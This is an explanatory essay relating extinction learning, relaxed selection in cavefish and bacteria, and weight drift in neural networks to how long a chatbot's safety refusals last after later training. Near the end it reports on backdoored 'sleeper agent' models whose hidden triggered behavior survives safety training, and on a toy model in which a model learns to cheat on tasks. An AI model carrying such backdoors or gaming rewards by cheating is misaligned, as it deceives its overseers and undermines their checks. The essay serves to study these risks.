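Behavior that was rewarded only some of the time tends to last longer after the rewards stop than behavior that was rewarded every time. In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported that people who had learned to blink at a signal kept blinking longer without reinforcement if only some of the earlier signals had come with a puff of air to the eye. Psychologists have since found this partial reinforcement extinction effect in many species. It is why people tend to give up quickly on a broken vending machine, which used to deliver every time, but may keep putting money into a broken slot machine for longer.

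The Rescorla-Wagner rule wrongly predicts that partly reinforced behavior disappears sooner than behavior that was always reinforced. If half of the tones come with a shock, the tone's weight settles around 0.5 instead of 1. Extinction then starts from a lower point, and with a learning rate of λ = 0.3, the prediction falls below 0.1 after five tones without a shock, compared with seven for a tone that always came with a shock.

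The American psychologist Abram Amsel offered one of several explanations for why behavior lasts longer after partial reinforcement. An animal that expects food and doesn't get it becomes frustrated. An animal on partial reinforcement has often kept responding while frustrated and then received food, so it has learned to continue in the state that extinction produces. An animal that always got food experiences this frustration for the first time when the food stops.

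A second account, usually credited to John Capaldi, relies on memory for the previous trial. *Avian Emotions* (2019), a review of fear and frustration in birds, explains that partially reinforced animals learn to respond both after rewarded trials and after unrewarded ones. Animals that are always rewarded learn to respond only after a reward, so extinction removes the cue they were using. Bouton describes an experiment that fits this idea, in which animals received food after some signals and not others. They responded strongly on trials that followed food and weakly on trials that followed a signal alone. But birds also show the effect when trials are far apart, which a short-lived trace of the last trial can't explain, so the account needs either a longer memory or a contribution from frustration.

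Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed a timing-based explanation of the effect, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* (2017) summarizes. On their account, an animal's persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. If an animal gives up after ten missed rewards, one that used to get food on every trial will stop after ten trials, while one that got food on a quarter of trials will stop after about 40. On this account, the second animal seems more persistent only because the experimenter counts trials rather than missed rewards.

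This account predicts that the effect will vanish if both groups receive rewards at the same rate. A 12-second signal with food on half of trials and a 24-second signal with food on every trial both provide one reward per 24 seconds of signal. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025) matched the rates this way in mice and found no partial reinforcement effect in two experiments. According to the paper, earlier mouse studies that found the effect had not controlled the rate. Another recent study did control it and still reported the effect, but its groups were responding at different levels before extinction began, which makes their rates of decline hard to compare. I think the evidence from mice favors Gallistel and Gibbon's account for now, though one explanation is unlikely to cover every species and procedure.

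### Behavioral momentum

In John Nevin's theory of behavioral momentum, a behavior is like a moving object whose velocity is the rate of responding and whose mass is the rate of past reinforcement. A behavior should therefore be harder to stop in a situation where the animal has received more reward. This suggests that leaner reward does not always make a behavior last longer, despite the partial reinforcement effect.

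The theory separates how often an animal responds from how long the behavior persists. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that food given regardless of what the animal does should slow its responding but make the behavior more persistent, because the food adds to the total reinforcement in that situation. Clinicians have seen this pattern when treating harmful behavior. Rewarding a better alternative reduces the harmful behavior, but the extra rewards can make it more persistent.

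*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* (2018) gives an equation for this. Without any rewards for an alternative behavior, it reduces to

B_t / B_0 = 10^(−t(c + d × r) / √r)

where B_t / B_0 is the share of the original responding that remains after *t* sessions of extinction, and *r* is the past number of rewards per hour. The constant *c* measures how much it disrupts the behavior to break the link between response and reward, and *d* measures the disruption from the rewards' disappearance, which is larger when there used to be more of them. With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.01 (values I chose for illustration), three sessions of extinction leave 9% of responding after a history of 10 rewards an hour, 25% after 100 and 9% again after 1,000. Richer reward makes the behavior last longer until the rewards are so frequent that the animal can hardly fail to notice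 they have stopped. The partial reinforcement effect belongs at that upper end.

The size of each reward predicts persistence less reliably than the rate of reward does. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (2025) reports that reward size did not consistently affect persistence in two experiments with people. Earlier studies, mostly with pigeons, had mixed results.

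### Where the comparison with gradient training fails

When an animal expects a reward and gets none, it learns from the difference, so a rat that presses a lever eight times without getting food will press a little less. Gradient training often lacks this signal. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for Olmo 3 responds only to differences in score within a group of answers, so a chatbot whose eight refusals all score 0 goes on refusing exactly as before. To weaken the refusals, some other answer in the group has to score better.

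Other training can still damage a model's refusals, because they share weights with other behaviors. The rats in their home cages faced far less of this kind of loss. But a model that nobody is training does not change, so the passage of time alone cannot cause anything like spontaneous recovery. Renewal carries over better to models, because it requires only a learner that spreads its corrections over whatever cues are present, as gradient training does.

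The partial reinforcement effect is probably the finding that applies least well to language models. The three explanations for it rely on a feeling of frustration, a memory of the last trial's outcome and a running estimate of how often rewards arrive, and an ordinary language model has none of these during training. Its weights change after a reward, but its next prompt normally contains no record of that reward. However, a simulated reinforcement learner did show the effect in work by Redish and colleagues, which the 2013 paper on gradual extinction cites. That learner used the time since its last reward to judge which situation it was in.

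## What happens to a trait when natural selection stops maintaining it?

Natural selection maintains a trait much as continued reinforcement maintains a behavior. Animals with a damaged version of the trait leave fewer descendants, so mutations that damage it keep disappearing from the population. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines relaxed selection as an environmental change that removes or weakens a source of selection that used to be important in maintaining a trait. For example, fish that settle in a dark cave no longer have a use for eyes. Other sources of selection often remain. Some bushcrickets reproduce asexually and no longer need to hear a mate, yet they can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats.

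Lahti and colleagues describe eight possible outcomes. A trait can persist because it still serves an old function, because it has taken on a new one, or for no apparent reason. Steamer ducks, for example, can't fly but use their wings as oars. A trait can also fade while the genes for it stay intact. Moose that grow up where wolves have died out are less vigilant than other moose, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more vigilant. In the remaining cases the genes change, and the trait shrinks to a remnant or vanishes.

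Genes for an unused trait can decay through mutation accumulation, in which mutations that damage the trait are now harmless and some spread by chance. They can also decay through antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that damages the trait spreads because it improves another. Sometimes the improvement is simply that the animal avoids the trait's drawbacks. For example, some mosquitoes have an altered nerve enzyme that protects them from insecticide but does its ordinary job less well. Where nobody sprays, these mosquitoes tend to be smaller and less likely to survive the winter than those with the normal enzyme.

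The disadvantages of a trait can depend on the environment, too. Growing armor plates slows the growth of stickleback fish in fresh water but not in salt water. The disadvantages can also shrink over time. In one population of potato beetles, one disadvantage of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genetic changes compensated for it. A trait that a species has had for a long time may therefore do it little harm.

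### Why decay by chance is slow

Suppose a population has N animals, and so 2N copies of each gene. Each copy has a chance μ per generation of acquiring a mutation that breaks it, so 2N × μ broken copies appear in each generation. If the gene is useless, a broken copy is as likely as any other to be the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future, and its chance of taking over the population is 1/(2N). The rate at which the population loses the gene is therefore

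2N × μ × 1/(2N) = μ

The rate at which broken copies take over does not depend on population size, because a large population produces more of them but each one is proportionally less likely to take over. According to Lanfear (2014), this holds even when mutations interfere with one another's spread.

Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, estimated μ, the rate at which mutations break a gene, for the genes that fish use to see. They assumed that each letter of DNA mutates about once in 100 million generations, and the average vision gene is 1,091 letters long. Counting the kinds of mutation that clearly break a gene, such as one that ends the protein too early, they got a rate of 0.78 in a million per gene per generation. At that rate, an unused gene would last about 1.3 million generations on average, or roughly 5 million years for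 a fish with a four-year generation.

Without selection, a trait that needs many genes is lost sooner than one that needs few. Policarpo and colleagues examined 76 vision genes in one cavefish. If sight required all 76, the first would stop working after about 17,000 generations on average.

Even a tiny cost or benefit changes these figures a great deal. Let *s* be the proportional change in an animal's number of offspring from carrying one broken copy. A standard result in population genetics is that the rate of loss becomes

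μ × S / (1 − e^(−S)), where S = 4Ns

For a population of 10,000, the expected wait until a broken copy arises that will take over is as follows:

| Effect of each broken copy on number of offspring | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% more | 32,000 |
| 0.01% more | 315,000 |
| None | 1.3 million |
| 0.01% fewer | 17 million |
| 0.1% fewer | Practically forever |

A benefit of 0.01% makes a gene last 13 times as long as it would with no benefit, yet a field study could hardly detect a benefit that small. When a trait persists for no apparent reason, selection this weak may still be maintaining it. Lahti and colleagues suggest checking the genes behind the trait for signs that selection is still removing harmful mutations. The photosynthesis genes of dodder, a parasitic plant, show such signs.

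### Fear of absent predators

California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. Lahti and colleagues report that these squirrels still recognize a rattlesnake as dangerous and harass it by throwing sand, although they have lost almost all of their resistance to its venom. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for an estimated 3 million years, have lost both the recognition and the resistance, and they inspect a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture.

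Two species are a small sample, and they differ in more than their history with snakes. But other animals also tend to lose unused body traits before unused behaviors, and Lahti and colleagues offer two explanations. An animal that never meets a snake never performs its response, so selection can't act on the response, only on any disadvantage of keeping the ability. The response may also depend on parts of the brain that the animal needs for finding food or mates. Selection for those activities would then preserve the response too, an effect Lahti and colleagues call buttressing pleiotropy. Their case for it was plausible, but they had no direct demonstration in a wild population.

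Research on tammar wallabies suggests that a single remaining predator can also be enough to maintain defenses that evolved against several. This fits the table above, in which a small remaining benefit preserves a gene almost indefinitely.

The squirrel evidence also weakens one argument about human values. If a response can last 70,000 years without selection, the survival of friendship since the invention of writing is poor evidence that selection maintained it.

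A behavior can also fail while its mechanism still works. Village weaverbirds evolved to reject eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests, which they can do because each female's own eggs look alike and differ from other birds' eggs. People introduced weaverbirds to islands without cuckoos, and the eggs there became less consistent and less distinctive. The birds' ability to tell eggs apart is intact, but they now reject fewer foreign eggs because those eggs are harder to distinguish from their own. Counting only rejected eggs would wrongly suggest that the birds had lost the ability.

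### Why did cavefish lose their eyes?

The Mexican tetra is a small river fish. Some populations have lived in caves long enough to lose their eyes and most of their color. The cave and river forms can still interbreed, which makes the species convenient for genetic studies. Cave embryos begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate. Darwin attributed the blindness of cave animals to disuse, and for a long time most biologists thought random mutations had destroyed the eyes once selection stopped maintaining them.

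The genetic evidence doesn't fit that explanation well. Policarpo and colleagues searched 85 vision genes in a tetra from Pachón cave and found only one that was clearly broken. The fish went blind with almost all of these genes intact, so their slow breakage can hardly have caused the blindness. Mutations that change when and where genes are active are more likely causes, and these could have spread by chance or by selection.

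Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) argue in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* that selection drove the loss of traits in cavefish. They compared the genomes of 248 tetras from 18 cave populations and eight surface populations. When a helpful mutation spreads quickly, it carries the neighboring DNA with it and leaves a stretch with unusually little variation, called a selective sweep. On average, about 21% of the genome showed signs of selection in the cave populations and 14% in the surface populations. In cavefish, the affected genes included many for eye development. The mutations in these sweeps were about 150,000 to 190,000 generations old, close to the estimated time the fish entered the caves, 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago.

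A sharp fall in population size can produce a similar pattern, but Moran and colleagues used a method that accounts for past population sizes. It is harder to know what selection favored. Many eye genes have other functions, so a sweep near one doesn't show that blindness itself was an advantage.

The dates are also uncertain. At the rate Policarpo and colleagues estimated, a fish that had spent 160,000 to 190,000 generations in the dark should have about 10 to 12 broken vision genes out of 85, instead of just one. They take the low count as a sign that the cave populations are very recent. Interbreeding with river fish could also have replaced broken genes with working ones. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) models this interbreeding mathematically and calculates how strongly selection must favor blindness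 for it to evolve while sighted fish keep arriving.

Selection could have removed the eyes through a gene that also affects taste. Cave embryos have stronger signaling from the gene *sonic hedgehog*, which kills lens cells but also produces more taste buds. If extra taste buds help a fish find food in the dark, selection for taste would destroy the eyes as a side effect. Direct evidence that small eyes help comes from a different cave animal, a shrimp-like crustacean. *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint* describes a 1992 study that compared animals with and without mates and found that selection favored smaller eyes in caves and larger eyes in springs, for reasons that remain unclear.

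Decay by chance is easier to see in fish that have been in caves longer. In the blind Cuban cavefish *Lucifuga dentata*, 19 of the 76 vision genes were broken. If all 76 were free to decay, the broken share after *t* generations should be about 1 − e^(−μt), so a share of one quarter gives

t = −ln(0.75) / (0.78 × 10^(−6)) ≈ 369,000 generations

This is close to the 367,779 generations that Policarpo and colleagues got from a fuller calculation. Two other methods, based on changes in the genes that don't necessarily break them, gave about 1.3 to 1.5 million years. The results agree if a generation lasts about four years, which is a guess.

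The slowest decay was in blind North American cavefish. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes and the Age of Eastern North American Subterranean Ecosystems* (Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these fish had lost between 10% and 48% of the light-related genes sampled, over an estimated 114,000 to 768,000 generations in caves. Even in the species that had lived in caves longest, about half of the genes for detecting light still appeared to work. But the dates come from counting broken genes and assuming that the genes decay by chance, so they can't be used to prove that assumption. The dates would also double if the true mutation rate were half the assumed rate.

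Many biologists now think chance and selection both matter. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, concluded that the two acted together. *Subterranean mammals show convergent regression in ocular genes and enhancers* suggests that in burrowing mammals, selection may have shut down the eye first, and the remaining vision genes then decayed by chance. If so, a species could lose a trait quickly but keep most of the genes for it for a very long time.

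### Bacteria that live on glucose

Nobody observed the tetras going blind, but biologists have observed a similar process in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for about 6.6 generations on glucose, the only food in the flask that the ancestor could use. The ancestor could also live on many other foods, so the experiment shows what happens to those abilities when selection no longer obviously maintains them. Researchers freeze samples along the way so they can directly compare the bacteria with their ancestors.

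In a doctoral thesis from Lenski's laboratory, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) tested how well the bacteria used different foods, on plates with a dye that responds to respiration. Cooper and Lenski published the central findings the same year. Of 64 foods that gave usable results, the populations had become consistently worse at using nine by generation 2,000 and 16 by generation 10,000, and the number was still 16 at generation 20,000. The losses came mostly when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest, which suggests that mutations that helped them grow on glucose also damaged their other abilities.

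Cooper had a second reason to attribute the losses to antagonistic pleiotropy. Three of the populations had become "mutators", with defective DNA repair and about 100 times the usual mutation rate. If unused abilities were decaying by chance, these populations should have lost many more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary population should have acquired only about 25 mutations by chance in 10,000 generations, and perhaps one of these would have affected a result on the plates.

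The clearest case is the sugar ribose, which all 12 populations lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. The deletions responsible occur unusually often, and bacteria that have one grow slightly better on glucose.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, of *E. coli*, challenged the broader conclusion. They noticed that the dye test showed the bacteria getting worse at using glucose itself, even though their fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. So they measured growth rates instead, mostly on foods for which the dye test had shown losses. The table counts combinations of one bacterial line and one food, compared with the ancestor:

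| Generation | Lines | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Ordinary | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutator | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Ordinary | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutator | 39 | 115 |

After 50,000 generations on glucose, the ordinary lines had improved on other foods more often than they had declined. The mutators had declined badly, with five of the seven worse at using almost every other food. Decay by chance predicts this pattern, which took more than 20,000 generations to become obvious.

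Some of the lost abilities were damaged rather than gone. Leiby and Marx found 61 cases in which a mutator could no longer grow on a food at 37°C, the temperature of the experiment. In 35 of them, it could still grow at 30°C. Proteins with many small defects often hold their shape better at lower temperatures, which suggests that the proteins needed for growth were still there but unstable.

In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), a commentary on this work, Cooper accepted that mutation accumulation was turning the mutators into glucose specialists and that the dye test was a less reliable guide to fitness than growth rate, but noted that some early losses still looked like results of selection. Leiby and Marx agree that such cases exist, including ribose, so the dispute is over how typical they are.

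The improvements on other foods have at least two plausible explanations. Some mutations that help with glucose also help with other sugars, because the cell takes them in through the same system. The bacteria also release acetate as they grow, and dying cells leak nutrients, so selection may have continued to reward the ability to use foods the experimenters don't supply. Growth on acetate was the most widespread improvement at generation 20,000. Olmo 3's refusals present a similar difficulty, because a dataset with no safety category may still have rewarded safety. Selection on the genes that remain in use is also hard to predict. *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, 2022) followed the populations for 62,750 generations and found that the pattern of selection differed from one population to another.

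### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

A trait that natural selection no longer maintains can be lost, but not after any fixed time. If losing it brings an advantage, or if it shares genes with something that selection is changing, it can disappear in a few thousand generations, as ribose use did. Otherwise it may last for hundreds of thousands of generations. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that specifically looked for a role of selection in trait loss found one, although researchers may well have chosen to look where they expected it.

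On this view, a chatbot's refusals could last a long time after safety training without further reward. How long they lasted would depend largely on whether later training on mathematics and code changed the weights that produce them. Researchers can measure this as gradient overlap, which is analogous to shared genes.

But a training update usually damages an unused behavior as a side effect of learning something else, whereas mutations occur in used and unused genes alike, and selection then removes some of the mutations. Forgetting in networks is therefore probably closer to antagonistic pleiotropy than to mutation accumulation, and the wait of 1.3 million generations has no equivalent in training steps. A single model also can't recover a lost trait from a surrounding population, as a cavefish population can when river fish swim in.

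Refusing also differs from a physical trait in that it uses no food and doesn't slow growth, so keeping the behavior when it is unused may put a network at almost no disadvantage. A developer can still create a disadvantage by accident. If later training rewards a model for being helpful and its grader marks down every refusal, including the sensible ones, then refusing becomes more like a stickleback's armor in fresh water than a cavefish's unused vision gene, and training will tend to remove it.

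## What happens inside a neural network to a behavior the loss no longer measures?

While a chatbot trains only on mathematics and code, its refusals go unused, like a cavefish's genes for sight. Even if the refusals shared no weights with the new skills, training noise and weight decay (which pulls every weight toward zero) could change the weights that produce them. Training would not correct the change, because the loss no longer measures refusals.

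### Free directions

Near a minimum of the loss, a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about

½ × δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving a distance *d* in a direction with curvature *h* raises the loss by ½hd², and the gradient then pushes the weights back with strength *hd*. If *h* is zero, the move costs nothing and nothing pushes back. This is a free direction, a change to the weights that leaves the current training loss the same.

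Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model answers a request with probability sigmoid(s), where

s = a + b × (how harmful the request looks)

An imperfect detector assigns a harmfulness of 1 to a bomb request and 0.1 to a mathematics problem. Later training contains only mathematics problems, for which s = a + 0.1b. The loss is ½(s − 3)², so it is zero whenever a + 0.1b = 3.

| a | b | Training loss | Mathematics problems answered | Bomb requests answered |
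|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | −6 | 0 | 95% | 8% |
| 3.3 | −3 | 0 | 95% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

The free direction lowers *a* by 0.1 for every 1 that it adds to *b*. A model that moves along it loses its refusals without any change in its training loss or its mathematics. Raising *a* alone by 0.5 would instead increase the loss by 0.125, so later updates would undo it.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains why large networks have so many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. If a network with D weights fits n training values exactly, then under a standard condition the weight settings that fit form a surface with D − n dimensions. A network with a million weights that fits 100,000 values could therefore move in 900,000 independent directions without losing its fit. Language models don't reach zero loss, so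 their loss is better described as nearly flat in many directions, with only a weak push back when the weights move.

### Noise and the pull toward flatter solutions

A flat loss doesn't by itself change a network's weights. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024), simulated networks trained with plain gradient descent stopped changing once they had learned the task. Training a language model is noisier, because each step uses a small random batch of data and the gradient differs from batch to batch.

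Noise makes the weights wander randomly along the free directions, but it also has a systematic effect. Ratzon and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (xy)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Suppose x = 2 and y = 0, and noise moves y to 0.1. The gradient pushes y back with strength 2x²y = 0.8 and pushes x toward zero with strength 2xy² = 0.04. If noise had moved y to −0.1, the push on y would reverse, but x would still be pushed toward zero because y is squared. Noise in y that averages to zero therefore still shrinks x steadily. The curvature in the y direction is 2x², so as x shrinks, the weights move toward the flatter part of the valley.

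In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues derived a general version of this for networks trained on randomly perturbed labels. The loss first falls to zero, and then the network moves much more slowly among the zero-loss solutions toward ones whose outputs on the training data are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to other kinds of noise. With a learning rate of η, the slow movement becomes substantial after roughly 1/η² steps, or about a million steps at η = 0.001.

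This movement changes what a network does outside its training data. In one experiment by Blanc and colleagues, a model had to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. It quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but it went on to recover the rest of the matrix only when trained with the noise. The drift was an improvement in this case, but a chatbot that drifts toward a flatter solution while training on mathematics could end up refusing more or less, because flatness depends only on the current data.

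The theory assumes small learning rates and simpler training rules than those behind most language models. Its time scale also doesn't apply to every network. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied several small networks in which the rate of drift was proportional to η³, so halving the learning rate would slow drift eightfold. The noise came from inputs the networks had learned to ignore, and drift was faster when those inputs were more varied.

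### Weight decay

Weight decay needs no noise. In the common version, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay setting. If the current loss depends on a weight, the gradient rebuilds it. If not, the weight shrinks exponentially and halves after

ln 2 / (η × λ) steps

| Learning rate (η) | Decay (λ) | Steps for an unused weight to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 |
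| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 6.9 million |

A decay of 0.1 is realistic. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses that value, though it puts usual values at around 0.05. At the settings in the first row, a weight that went unused for 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's pretraining, would keep only 1.4% of its size. Fine-tuning usually shrinks unused weights much less. The experiments in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) lasted 62,500 steps with an initial learning rate of 0.000005 and a decay of 0.01, which would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.3%.

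A behavior can fade faster than any single weight. If a signal passes through three unused weights in a row and each one halves, the signal falls to an eighth. But passive decay is far too slow to explain a sudden loss. Suppose a model stops refusing after five passes through 100 fine-tuning examples in batches of 10. Those 50 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.15% at the faster settings in the table, so the updates must have changed the refusals directly. The early forgetting of facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) has a similar cause. Removing the single strongest direction from each update kept a model's recall of old facts close to its original 87%.

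Weight decay also shrinks weights whether or not they hold useful knowledge. *Learning to Forget* (2026) treats it as a forgetting mechanism and argues that a single fixed rate suits continual learning badly, because some weights hold knowledge worth keeping and others need to change quickly. It proposes learning a separate rate for each weight.

### Fast suppression, slow erosion

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest direct test in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which, for example, each hidden symbol had six possible expansions, then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. Any probability the model gave to the deleted expansions now raised the loss, so training pushed it to stop writing them. But nothing in the new data tested whether the model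 could still read them.

The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from half to nearly zero. When these expansions appeared earlier in a sequence, the model could still use them to predict what came next about as well as before. This ability lasted orders of magnitude longer, but it eventually faded too.

Across three learning rates η, the time the model took to stop writing the expansions scaled as 1/η and the time it took to stop understanding them scaled as 1/η², as one would expect if a steady push caused the suppression and noise caused the later erosion. With the optimizer that Luo and colleagues used, each step changes a weight by roughly η, so in t steps a weight moves about ηt if every step goes in the same direction, but only about η√t if the directions are random. At η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps with a steady push and 10,000 steps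 with noise.

They checked this by changing the loss so that it ignored expansions the model had already made very unlikely. The suppression leveled off, but the erosion continued on the same schedule. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the erosion, and strong enough weight decay made it happen sooner.

Similar things happened with natural language. When a transformer that had learned English and French was trained only on English, it stopped producing French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less easily afterward. An English–Turkish version gave similar results. In larger models for writing code, this gap between losing the behavior and losing the internal processing appeared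 only in some cases.

If the mathematics data neither reward nor penalize refusing, the chatbot's refusals are more like reading the deleted expansions than writing them, so they should erode slowly. If later training rewards answering everything, refusals could disappear quickly while the model still recognizes harmful requests, and a few safety examples might bring them back. But the French experiment suggests that erosion may not be very slow even without a penalty, since 100 steps is a short stretch of training.

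### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have found that in animals, too, different neurons come to respond to a familiar place or smell over days and weeks, although the animals' behavior stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on it.

Ratzon and colleagues asked whether continued noisy learning could cause this. They trained a small network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. The network learned the task quickly, and many of its units began responding to particular positions. When the researchers kept training it for much longer, the loss stayed roughly constant, but the units changed which positions they responded to. Fewer units remained active, and each active one carried more information about position. The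 researchers also ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks and learning rules, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow movement among good solutions.

Ratzon and colleagues also analyzed recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, in mice and rats from four laboratories. As the animals spent more time in the same environment, over hours or days, fewer cells responded to location, and those that did were more informative. A fifth dataset, from mice that already knew their environment well, showed neither trend. The researchers think such animals have reached a later phase, in which cells keep changing but the overall statistics don't. The recordings are consistent with noisy learning, but they can't rule out other causes.

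Performance can survive drift partly because the parts of a system that read a representation can adjust along with it. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report that performance holds up under drift while a learning signal keeps realigning the output weights, and gets worse when they freeze those weights and remove the signal. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a decoder that had learned to read a network's original representation failed quickly as the network drifted among equally good solutions.

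Refusal may depend on a fixed decoder of this kind. Training on mathematics could change how the model represents requests, and the parts that use those representations for mathematics would change too. But this training would not correct the part that turns "this is harmful" into a refusal, so that part might no longer match the representations it reads.

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. Without practice on earlier tasks, accuracy on most of them fell to near chance. When they mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks, accuracy nearly always stayed at 95% or higher, even though the representation of an early task changed a great deal (its correlation with the original fell to 0.59). In a separate image-recognition network, they kept the practice examples but also penalized changes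 to the first task's representation. The penalty reduced drift but made the network worse at learning new tasks, and occasional practice protects the behavior without it.

Drift may strengthen a behavior that training still maintains. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) modeled drift as random movement among weight settings that produce the same output. Most of these settings had many neurons that were silent or at maximum activity. Small weight changes don't affect such neurons, so drift tended to make the behavior more robust but also harder to modify. A behavior outside the training signal doesn't get this benefit, because it doesn't limit where the weights can drift.

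### Behaviors that later training leaves alone

Some unrewarded behaviors last through a good deal of further training, though drift alone would eventually erase them. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained language models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. When that training didn't include the cue, it never triggered the behavior, so there was no error to correct.

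Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two Llama models. Whether the behavior survived depended on the model, the optimizer used to plant it, and whether the researchers also trained the model to imitate written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those Anthropic had reported. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that continuing to train the same small set of add-on weights that held the planted behavior eroded it more than training a new set or the whole model did.

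Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a model on one conditional behavior and then on an unrelated one. Over 115 experiments, the second training erased about 56% of the original behaviors. In the remaining cases, the original behavior survived in full or in part, or its cue now triggered the new behavior. The original never survived in full when the two cues were of the same general kind, such as two place names, which is what one would expect if a behavior lasts because later training does not alter its mechanism.

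These cases probably favor persistence, because the researchers had trained the behaviors to nearly perfect reliability and each depended on a narrow cue that ordinary data seldom contain. Refusal, by contrast, depends on recognizing many kinds of harm, which draws on general knowledge that almost any further training will change.

### Lock-in among equally rewarded behaviors

Reinforcement learning has a kind of free direction in behavior itself. If two ways of solving a coding task earn the same reward, so does any mixture of them, and the reward alone doesn't determine which way the model will end up using. The research group Geodesic analyzed this with a toy model in which each behavior *i* has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability p_i. Training changes each score in proportion to

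p_i × (r_i − average reward)

where r_i is the reward for that behavior. Two equally good behaviors have the same value in parentheses, so the more common one gains more.

Suppose a model starts out solving the task in way A 20% of the time and in way B 10% of the time, and fails the other 70%. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.3. A's score rises in proportion to 0.14 and B's in proportion to 0.07. Following the equations forward gives these results:

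| Failures | Way A | Way B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 14 |

A takes over even though the reward never favored it over B. The gap widens only while the model sometimes fails, since equal rewards produce no updates. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that in this idealized setting the ratio between two equally good behaviors always grows, while behaviors that earn less than the best eventually disappear. Lock-in can happen even from an equal start, because training uses a limited sample of answers and early luck can decide the outcome. Geodesic found that outcomes varied more with small samples and high learning rates.

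If a safe way of doing a task earns as much reward as an unsafe one, being common at the start could therefore protect the safe way, even if nothing rewards safety itself. That protection fails if the unsafe way earns even slightly more. Geodesic tried a version in which honest work succeeded 80% of the time and cheating always succeeded. When cheating was rare at first, the model learned honest work, but with enough further training it switched to cheating. Geodesic offers all this as intuition, not as evidence about real language models.

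Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered science questions labeled A and refused the same questions when they were labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The reward selected for Alice because she answered A questions, which also made the model refuse B questions as she did.

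## How much safety training is left after a model is trained on other things?

In the Alice and Bob experiment, a behavior disappeared because researchers had deliberately tied it to another one. Ordinary later training often weakens refusals too, even though no developer deliberately ties them to a subject like mathematics. The measured loss ranges from a few points to nearly total.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

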